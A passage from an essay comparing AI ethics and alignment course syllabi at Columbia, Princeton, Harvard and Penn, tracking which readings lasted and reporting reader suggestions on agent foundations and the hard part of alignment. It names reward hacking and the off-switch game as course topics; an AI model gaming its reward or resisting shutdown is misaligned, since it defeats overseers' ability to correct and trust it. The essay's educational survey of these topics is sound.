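| "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) | A system learns a reward from people's choices between examples of its behaviour | Princeton 2025; Harvard 2025; Penn 2026 |
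| "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022) | RLHF makes a language model better at doing what users ask | Princeton 2025; Harvard 2025; Penn 2026 |
| Chouldechova and colleagues on a child-protection hotline (2018) | An algorithm helps staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate | Columbia 2018; Princeton 2025 |

The problems listed in "Concrete Problems" have lasted better in syllabi than the paper itself. Henderson's suggested readings for 2025 do not include it, but two of its problems now have their own sessions. Reward hacking appears in Harvard's lecture titles for both years, and scalable oversight had a week each at Princeton in 2025 and in Liokumovich's course. Teachers who can assign experiments on these problems have less need for a paper that proposes studying them.

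Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has stayed on syllabi because it states the problem of learning what a person wants as a game with exact rules, which a teacher can apply to robots, LLMs or pure theory. The off-switch game has lasted for the same reason. Both fit best in mathematical courses, where it matters less that they differ so much from present systems.

The older concerns persisted. DeChant assigned the child-protection study in a class on fairness and inequality. Seven years later, Henderson suggested it for a class on the wider setting in which people use AI, alongside papers on legal research tools and on AI in military decisions.

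The newer courses rarely assign whole books. DeChant required three, but Henderson's reading list consists of papers, articles and a court case. DeChant gave two classes and part of a third to *Moral Machines*. Henderson's list has no direct replacement for the book but still covers its subject. Under scalable oversight, it included tests of whether models behave ethically in text-based games and of which moral beliefs they express. Neither Princeton nor Harvard has a session on predictive policing or European data protection law, both of which were on the Columbia schedule. Joanna Bryson's 2018 question of whether robots deserve moral consideration has returned at Harvard as model welfare.

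### Why the idealised models lost ground

Teachers have said little about why they dropped particular material. The Fields Institute warns students that the weekly topics may change because the field is developing rapidly. Barak wants to catch up on recent results, which favours new papers over classics, regardless of quality.

The idealised models also came up in the replies to Barak's request for suggestions. One reader was surprised that nobody had proposed agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be a goal-directed agent, and recommended work on Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can trust the reasoning of a smarter one. The reader admitted that only a small core of researchers still works on fully solving decision theory for alignment, and that even this seemed "a bit of a detour". This gives teachers who want students to join an active area of research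 a reason to choose other topics.

Another reader wanted Barak to teach obstacles that any solution would have to overcome. For example, if people get only one chance to make a fully superhuman AI safe, a method that requires observing such an AI first cannot work. Classroom experiments on current models cannot test this argument, because its strength depends on how much a superhuman system would differ from those models. A course consisting only of experiments might therefore leave out the most worrying cases.

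A third suggestion was to teach the hard part of alignment, meaning how to give a model the right values and be certain that they will hold as it becomes more capable. One respondent compared this to P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers have proved that whole classes of direct approaches fail, so those who hope to solve it often work on related problems. The respondent thought alignment researchers were in a similar position and had moved to problems where they could make some progress.

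The comparison is a fair defence of teaching experiments, but only if the smaller problems lead back to the large one. Complexity theorists have proofs that certain approaches cannot work, but alignment has no such proofs, so a teacher has to judge which experiments matter. Another comment in the exchange raised the more practical difficulty that there were still no good resources that clearly stated what the hard part was, let alone how to do research on it.
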